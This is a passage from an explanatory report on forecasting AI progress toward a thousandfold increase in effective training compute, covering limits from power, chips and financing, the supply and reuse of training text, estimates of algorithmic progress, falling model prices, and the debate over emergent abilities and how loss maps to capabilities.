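A nine-month run of $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations would need about 53 million H100 equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. This assumes that each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and that 40% of that capacity goes to useful work. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million of these equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

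AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles faster, every seven months (3.3-fold growth a year), because newer chips do more with the same power. Multiplying this by the 1.4-fold yearly increase in the length of training runs gives 4.6-fold growth a year, which is within Epoch's interval for growth in training compute.

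A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the capacity for 2028 is already under construction or at least announced. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100 equivalents. A nine-month training run on the whole site, starting in November 2026, would use 28 times as much compute as Grok 4, which would match the trend of fivefold growth per year. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at its Hyperion site by January 2028. A nine-month run there would reach 70 times Grok 4's compute by autumn 2028, compared with almost 190 times if the trend continued. To stay on the trend, developers would have to train across several sites or finish larger ones than they have announced.

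Grid connections are part of the difficulty. A site that already has a large connection and permits is worth much more than undeveloped land, and one developer rarely controls enough such sites. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack is therefore leasing five sites from different developers, each with 168 to 430 megawatts for computing equipment.

**Chips.** An AI chip combines a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and an advanced package that joins them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. After TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this packaging, expanded its plants, memory became the main shortage. All three makers of high-bandwidth memory are effectively sold out, and Epoch expects this to continue through 2027.

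Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They can get more processors by outbidding phone makers. They have almost no other buyers to outbid for memory, so getting more of it requires new factories. Processor production could become a tighter limit when the next chips move to a newer manufacturing process.

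**Money.** The cloud companies known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grows by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would exceed operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies have started to raise money elsewhere, and Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder.

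Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, has promised to cover losses on most of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of the debt covered by this promise pays 5.75% interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without the promise, at 8.5%. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

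The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of computing to power, 53 million H100 equivalents would draw 59 gigawatts. If efficiency keeps improving by a third each year, as it did at OpenAI, the same amount of computing would need about 19 gigawatts by the end of 2029. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost a little under $1 trillion. The run would cost much less, because the chips would work for years afterwards, but somebody would have to finance the whole cluster.

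Hyperscalers are on course to spend a combined $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* then stays between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. If spending leveled off like that, the computing capacity added each year would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year.

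The leading developers could increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, fourfold annual growth would require total AI investment to more than double each year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

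**Length of the run.** A developer with a deadline can get more compute by starting earlier, but then has to use older chips and methods. If these improve at a continuous rate $r$, the work done in a run of $T$ years is proportional to $Te^{-rT}$, which is greatest when $T = 1/r$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so $r = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$ and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once they do, the fivefold yearly growth in training compute drops to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster.

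On present evidence, memory will be the first limit on growth in training compute. At about the same time, training runs will reach their best length, so extending them further won't help. From about 2028, capital is the most likely limit, and developers will also find it harder to increase their shares of world compute. Electricity mostly adds delay, since developers have kept finding sites. A reasonable central projection is that compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and threefold a year after that, reaching the thousandfold mark in the second half of 2030. If it grows twofold a year after 2027, it reaches that mark in early 2032.

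### The stock of text

At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute. A run the size of Grok 4 would need about 41 trillion tokens, and one a thousand times larger would need 1,300 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion usable tokens, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses the same range. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a single pass over all that text would stop being enough between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

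That date depends heavily on the assumptions. Developers who overtrain their models need the text sooner. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio Mohri and colleagues take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, a run with Grok 4's compute would already need over 220 trillion tokens. Carefully filtered text is scarcer. One widely used collection keeps about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and contains 3.8 trillion tokens.

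### Repeating text

Developers who run short can train on the same text more than once. The standard way to allow for this is to count repeated tokens at a discount:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U + \eta(D-U)]^{\beta}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of different tokens, $D$ is the total including repeats, and $\eta$ is the value of a repeated token compared with a new one. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a law of this kind in 2023. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) recounts their finding that repeating data for up to four passes (or epochs) worked almost as well as using new data, that further passes gave useful gains until about 16, and that the gains ended at about 40.

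Later measurements show that these numbers depend on the model and its budget. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, and compared each with models that had seen only new text. In the second pass a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeats fell to one half after about

$$R_c \approx 2.7\,(D/N)^{0.24}$$

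passes, which is five or six at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300.

Chai and Xiong also found a fault in the discount formula. Under the formula, repeated text can be useless but not harmful, so a model should never be worse after several passes than after one, but in about a quarter of the cases they could check, it was. They got a much better fit by treating repeats as new text and adding a penalty that grows with $(R-1)N/U$, where $R$ is the number of passes. This cut the typical error from 13% to 3%.

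With this penalty, only a limited amount of compute is useful for a fixed collection of text. For one billion tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from training a 297-million-parameter model for 5.6 passes, and any further compute raised it. But Chai and Xiong used a single training recipe throughout. Mohri and colleagues adjusted the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, and their smallest model was still improving after about 150 passes over 670 million tokens. The limit therefore depends partly on the recipe. It also has to hold at sizes at least 100,000 times those in Chai and Xiong's grid before it is much use for projecting a thousandfold run.

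Developers also have to choose between repeating a small amount of good text and using more of the web once. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that, for German models with a fixed training budget, several passes over a high-quality selection worked better than one pass over a broader one. Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage reverses with enough compute. They compared a sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, and models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. They estimate that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat a standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations, twice the size of the thousandfold run, so the text that developers now discard may become useful at about the time they need it.

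A developer who has run out of text can also put the extra compute into a larger model. If the thousandfold run makes a single pass over 240 trillion tokens, it has enough compute for 350 trillion parameters. The corrected Chinchilla formula then gives a reducible loss of 0.016, compared with 0.014 if text were unlimited. The difference is equivalent to losing about half the compute, which fivefold annual growth makes up in six months. With the published constants, the shortage is equivalent to losing eleven twelfths of the compute, a delay of about a year and a half. Both estimates extrapolate the formula very far beyond its data, and such a large model would be expensive to run. Still, they suggest that a shortage of text would slow progress without stopping it.

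### Synthetic text

Synthetic data is text that a model has written, either from scratch or by rephrasing something a person wrote. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining* describes rephrased web pages as a workable alternative to repeating data. A forecaster would need to know how many synthetic tokens are worth one human token when training large models, and there is no established figure. Mohri and colleagues point out that this figure depends on why poor text helps. If poor text contains information that good text lacks, synthetic text adds to the supply of good text but can't replace the poor text. If poor text mainly discourages memorisation, synthetic text could do that better.

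Their experiments give some idea of which errors matter. Adding documents with the words in random order eventually improved the larger models, and random strings of letters did little harm. They expect fluent falsehoods to be worse, because a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn that falsehood. In a small check of pages on exam topics from a web archive, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one. The archive dates from before 2023 and probably contains little AI-generated text. Nobody knows whether the growing share of such text on the web will make newer archives less useful for training.

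## Adjusting for better algorithms and better data

A training run in 2030 should achieve more with each operation than one in 2026, because researchers keep improving model designs, training methods and training text. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed. For example, if a run uses $10^{26}$ operations and its methods need a quarter of the compute that 2024's methods needed, its effective compute is $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2024 terms. A forecaster can put that figure into a scaling law fitted to models from 2024.

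### How to measure a saving

Researchers measure the improvement from a new method by dividing the compute an old method needs to reach a given loss or benchmark score by the compute the new method needs to reach it. They call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations and the new one needs $2 \times 10^{22}$, the gain is fourfold.

Researchers can estimate the gains by training models with and without a change, or by comparing models that other people have published. Experiments can isolate the effect of one change, but they are expensive at large sizes. Comparisons of published models cover larger models but combine the effects of everything that changed between them.

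### Halving every eight months

The best-known estimate is observational. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank, an older test corpus. They took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that better methods act like a larger model and more text:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{r_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{r_D t})^{\beta}}$$

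Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $r_N$ and $r_D$ are the rates at which progress increases the effective value of each parameter and each token. Compute is proportional to $ND$, so the compute needed falls at a rate of $r_N + r_D$. After comparing about 90 versions of the formula, Ho and colleagues settled on a combined rate of 0.99 a year. At this central estimate, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls 2.7-fold each year, which later authors usually round to three.

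Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold, and most of that came from bigger training runs. But no comparison in the dataset showed even a 10,000-fold saving. Ho and colleagues also warned that the effects of better methods and bigger runs are hard to separate because the two arrived together.

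*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how much this could matter. The measured rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss divided by the effect of more text. If the developers with the most text also have the best methods, the fit overrates text and makes progress look too slow. However, comparison with controlled experiments suggests the opposite error. The observational exponent for text is only about 0.04, while the corrected Chinchilla fit, which comes from such experiments, gives 0.37. The smaller exponent makes progress look about nine times too fast. With this first-pass correction, the saving would be about 12% a year.

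### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues assumed that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small models. They removed modern components, such as the optimiser or the way the network encodes word order, one at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the oldest design, but the full set gave only 7.9-fold. A forecaster who multiplies the savings reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate progress.

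The oldest design was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. Nearly all large language models now use the transformer, which can process all the tokens of a training passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly poor loss, and a twenty-ninth to reach a better one.

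The saving grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply. If the reducible loss is $aC^{-\gamma}$ with the old method and $bC^{-\gamma'}$ with the new one, the saving at compute $C$ is the number $f$ for which the new method, given $C/f$, matches the old method given $C$. Solving for it gives

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\gamma'} C^{\,1-\gamma/\gamma'}$$

If a new training method has the same scaling exponent as the old one, it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If its exponent is higher, that proportion grows as developers scale up their training runs, even if nobody invents anything else.

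Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, roughly the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed 352-fold, Chinchilla's split between model size and training text cuts it another 3.7-fold, and everything else they included cuts it 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. At $10^{16}$ operations, the same innovations might cut compute only 20-fold.

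This extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI doubts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that it is very reliable. An earlier version of the paper put the gain above 20,000-fold at $10^{23}$ operations, which suggests how sensitive the total is. The evidence is stronger for the transformer's steeper curve than for the size of the gain, because the steeper curve appears within the measured range.

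A steeper scaling curve can mislead forecasters who use effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, trained with ever more compute. The models' compute saving grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers. The Chinchilla formula describes transformers, so its exponents already include the steeper curve. A forecaster who multiplies compute by the saving measured against LSTMs and puts the result into the Chinchilla formula counts the transformer's advantage twice and gets a date that is too early.

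The same mistake can happen on a smaller scale between successive generations of models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with $10^{25}$ operations in 2025 and a better one with $3 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken $10^{26}$ operations, so the saving looks 3.3-fold. But if the company ran the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old methods might need only $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to match them, a 2.5-fold saving. The rest of the apparent saving came from the larger training run. Davidson expects this error to be small in practice, because companies probably compare each model with a recent one, and asks them to publish the figures needed to check this.

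### Better text or better models

These estimates are all called algorithmic progress, but much of the progress they measure may come from better training data. Millidge (2025) argued this from experience, without detailed measurements, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026) then tested the claim in a small-scale experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

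For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public text corpus from that year and an open model recipe that reflected the publicly known techniques of the time. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and corpus with up to $10^{19}$ operations. They couldn't use loss to compare the models because the training texts differed, so they tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

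At $10^{19}$ operations, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and improvements in models reduced it 3.7-fold. The effects were mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Together they reduced the compute needed 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The 2019 corpus contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The makers of later corpora scraped far more of the web and filtered it more cleverly, for example with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

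The result may not carry over to frontier models. Grok 4 used about fifty million times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han point out that a small model has limited capacity, so learning poor text leaves less for good text, while a large model can learn both. Consistent with this, Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually did best on unfiltered text. Strict filtering also leaves less text. Frontier developers may train on a hundred times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends, so they would have to repeat the filtered text dozens of times.

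The 3.7-fold figure for models may understate their importance. Many changes to model design keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These changes let developers use more chips, so their benefit is counted as growth in physical compute. The experiment also left out synthetic text. If synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute for new human text, the largest source of savings in this experiment could run out, because filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much.

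### How uncertain the rate is

Epoch AI collected the published estimates, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote the essay, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. His guess covers all training, including post-training, for which there is very little public data.

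The range is wide partly because one method compares models with similar scores and measures how fast their training compute falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate held, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year. The method gives more plausible estimates when it uses more models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) drew lines through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and found that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the approach behind the ECI, estimates about sixfold a year.

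Other methods give much lower figures. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a compute saving of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold saving to methods that all developers share, over a period in which frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold. If compute was growing fivefold a year, the saving was about 1.5-fold a year. The same study found that developers differed by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed to reach a given ability, so a single rate for the whole industry leaves out large differences between developers.

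Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Developers who are catching up can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold reduction, but only if the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. Distillation alone doesn't produce a model better than the best existing one.

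Catch-up rates are therefore a poor guide to when a dangerous capability will first appear, but a better guide to how soon others can copy it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling compute requirements could bring dangerous models within reach of small computing clusters that no government monitors. If the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell tenfold each year, it would fall a thousandfold in three years, to less than Chinchilla used. If it fell threefold each year, the same drop would take more than six years.

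### A worked example

If physical compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and better methods divide the compute needed for a given result by $s$ each year, effective compute takes $\ln(1000)/\ln(gs)$ years to grow a thousandfold. With $g = 4.5$ and no improvement in methods ($s = 1$), that is 4.6 years. If $s = 3$, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, and the time falls to 2.7 years.

Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both give the newest estimate of $g$, about fivefold. The dates below are when a run would reach a thousand times Grok 4's effective compute, measured relative to the methods of July 2025. They are based on the central projection from the inputs available to developers, in which physical compute keeps growing fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and threefold a year after that.

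| Saving per year | Basis | Years, if compute stays at fivefold | Date, if compute slows after 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Physical compute only | 4.3 | Second half of 2030 |
| 1.1× | Correction by Whitfill | 4.0 | Early 2030 |
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 3.3 | Early 2029 |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 2.9 | Mid-2028 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.6 | Early 2028 |
| 10× | Best guess by Epoch AI | 1.8 | Spring 2027 |

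Critics of counting only physical compute are right that ignoring savings from better algorithms and data makes the forecast date too late. The error is about two and a half years with a threefold saving, but only about half a year with the lowest estimate.

The tenfold rate is unsuitable for forecasting pretraining loss because it includes gains from post-training. A forecaster who uses it to project ability and later adds the gains from reinforcement learning would count those gains twice. For pretraining alone, a saving of twofold to threefold a year is a reasonable central range, which puts the thousandfold mark in 2028. This range may be slightly high for use with the Chinchilla formula, because the historical estimates behind the range include the switch to transformers.

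### What falling prices measure

Prices seem to be a simpler way to track progress, since companies publish what they charge even when they hide their training compute. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each.

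The 13-fold figure measures the fall in the price customers pay to use a finished model, at a level of performance that some model has already reached. It includes the effects of cheaper chips, competition and any losses companies accept to win customers. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up.

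Using this number as the saving in the worked example would be a mistake. Chip performance per dollar rose about 1.49-fold a year, and removing that gain still leaves 8.7-fold a year. *Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, removed the fall in hardware prices and looked only at open models to reduce the effect of competition. It found a saving of about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that the fall in prices, excluding hardware, is close to the pretraining rate from Ho and colleagues.

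Even an adjusted price can fall while training becomes less efficient. Overtraining a small model makes it cheaper to run but raises the compute needed to train it, so a forecaster who inferred training efficiency from the lower price would mistake an increase in training compute for a decrease.

A benchmark score also differs from a finished piece of work. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,200 models. The price per token, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more and more tokens. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data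 hardly changed Zhu's ranking of models but substantially changed the estimated yearly fall in price.

The 13-fold figure is most useful for estimating how quickly dangerous capabilities could become more accessible. If it applied to cyberattacks, an attack that cost $1,000 in model use when it first became possible would cost about $77 one year later. The figure doesn't show when a model will first be able to carry out the attack.

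### When experiments run short of compute

The dates in the table are based on a constant yearly saving after 2027, which may be too optimistic because compute grows more slowly from then on. Measured against LSTMs, the saving grew 63% a year while compute grew 4.1-fold a year, so the saving grows roughly as $C^{0.35}$. At that rate, the yearly saving is 1.75-fold when compute grows fivefold a year and 1.46-fold when it grows threefold. If compute stopped growing, this part of the saving would stop growing too.

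Researchers also need compute to discover better methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes multi-query attention, which reduces a model's memory needs. It seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became valuable as models grew. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many other ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company that can't run large experiments may discard good ideas and keep bad ones.

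Some evidence suggests that savings can continue anyway. Josephson's team combined three improvements that work at any scale and got a 3.5-fold saving on a model with 165 million parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on faster chips. However, many of DeepSeek's most useful techniques work best in large models. Epoch AI adds that abilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, a pattern more easily explained by better data than by methods that depend on scale.

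*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason why the problem may be smaller than past progress suggests. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Compute growth has not paused for long enough to test this.

The question matters little for the first thousandfold increase, because most of that increase happens before 2028. It matters more for the next one, which, with compute growing threefold a year, takes 3.8 years if the saving stays at 2.1-fold and 4.6 years if it falls to 1.5-fold.

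## Translating loss into what a model can do

To judge from a predicted loss whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, a forecaster has to know how ability changes as loss falls. This is the weakest step in the estimate. Loss falls predictably as compute increases, but the relationship between loss and ability differs from task to task, and for some tasks nobody has found a stable pattern.

Loss is hard to translate into abilities partly because an ability can depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a step in a calculation, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 90% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 0.105 to 0.010, which lowers the average loss by only 0.0001. The published and corrected Chinchilla constants give losses for the same model that differ by about 400 times that amount.

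### How steady progress can look sudden

If a task needs 50 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of its attempts, because $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. At 99% per step, it completes about 60%. Like the earlier formula for task length, this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them. The table below adds an invented rate of progress, in which each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per step.

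| Compute | Steps right | 50-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | 0.001% |
| 10× | 90% | 0.5% |
| 100× | 95% | 8% |
| 1,000× | 97.5% | 28% |
| 10,000× | 98.75% | 53% |
| 100,000× | 99.4% | 73% |

The error per step falls steadily, but the completion rate stays near zero in the first two rows and then climbs fast. An evaluator who gave the second model 100 tasks would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two completion rates would put a 50% success rate about a hundred tenfold increases away, when it is only three away. This is the mistake that critics of the narrow reading describe, and tracking the error per step avoids it.

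### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper listed dozens of examples, with the training compute at which each first appeared, and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, which its developers suspected was due to the model's design. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute.

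*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) argues that loss on broad text is predictable while specific abilities are not. It compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change abruptly while the average changes smoothly. One example is three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

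The best-known reply is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which puts the jumps down to how researchers score the answers. Suppose that the error per token falls as a power of model size, $(c/N)^{a}$. The model then gets one token right with probability $e^{-(c/N)^{a}}$, and a whole answer of $K$ tokens right with probability

$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-K(c/N)^{a}}$$

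For long answers, this curve stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the error per token changes gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, came from two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

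Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models that still scored near chance. They added that this early fall did not let anyone predict when the score would rise.

The addition figures from Ganguli and colleagues allow a rough check of how much of the jump in accuracy the scoring explains. Under the formula, $-\ln(\text{accuracy})$ is a power of model size, whatever the length of the answer. This quantity was 2.53 at 13 billion parameters and 0.22 at 175 billion, which gives an exponent of about 0.93. Extending the same curve down to 6 billion parameters gives an accuracy of 0.6%, consistent with the observed "under 1%". A smooth curve therefore fits the jump, but its exponent is nearly three times that of the size term in the Chinchilla formula. If the error on these digits had fallen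 only as fast as that term, the largest model would have scored about 35% instead of 80%. A fit to two points is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-3 models improved much faster at arithmetic than at predicting text in general. A forecaster who applied the general curve would have predicted that the skill would arrive later than it did.

A sudden jump in an all-or-nothing score can still be dangerous, even if a smoother score shows gradual progress. Many dangerous tasks, such as cyberattacks, fail if their last step fails, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for them. The smooth score is useful because it gives earlier warning.

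### Thresholds and luck

Some jumps in performance remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with equal loss did equally well, whatever their size or amount of training. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose.

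For the exams, Du and colleagues repeated the test with smoother scores. The probability the models assigned to the correct answer also showed the threshold, but the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, improved earlier. Schaeffer and colleagues saw the jumps in Google's LaMDA models vanish on this same score. However, a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses, so a smooth Brier curve doesn't prove that the ability was growing all along.

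The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't be compared with another developer's loss. More generally, loss is a better guide to what a model can do than size or compute. LLaMA-13B beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because its developers used more and better text. A forecaster who assumed that this ability required as much compute as GPT-3 used would have predicted too late a date for models that needed less.

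Chance also affects what a model can do. The random seed of a training run sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training text, and developers of large models rarely try more than one seed. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a series with one run per size could show a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers scored the models by their loss on the hardest token, so the choice of score had not created them.

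Zhao and colleagues found something similar in language models. They reset the last layer of a model with half a billion parameters in 80 different ways and trained each copy on text that was 10% exam questions. Some copies never learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer and scored near zero, while others did as well as guessing or better. A model three times the size learned the format every time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism. In models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, sudden gains came when the model learned the attention patterns a task needs, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on at each point.

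If this holds for large models, an ability may first appear earlier than the typical run suggests. Suppose five developers each train a model that has a 20% chance of learning some skill. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one model learns it, even though most evaluators would report that models of this size can't do it. In the addition experiments, the first successes came at model sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. All of these models were small, however, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to test whether the same pattern holds at that scale.

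### From compute to loss to accuracy

Developers who want to predict a benchmark score usually do it in two stages:

1. They train a series of small models and fit a curve from compute to loss, often the loss on the benchmark's correct answers.
2. They fit a second, S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy.
3. They put the planned compute into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second.

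Meta used this method for Llama 3. Its weakness is that errors in the first curve, which predicts loss, grow in the second, which predicts accuracy. If accuracy on a test rises from 25% to 80% while loss falls by 0.2, an error of 0.04 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 11 percentage points. For a compute-optimal run a hundred times the size of Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give losses 0.08 apart, which shifts the predicted accuracy by 22 points.

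A group at Apple leaves out the middle stage. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

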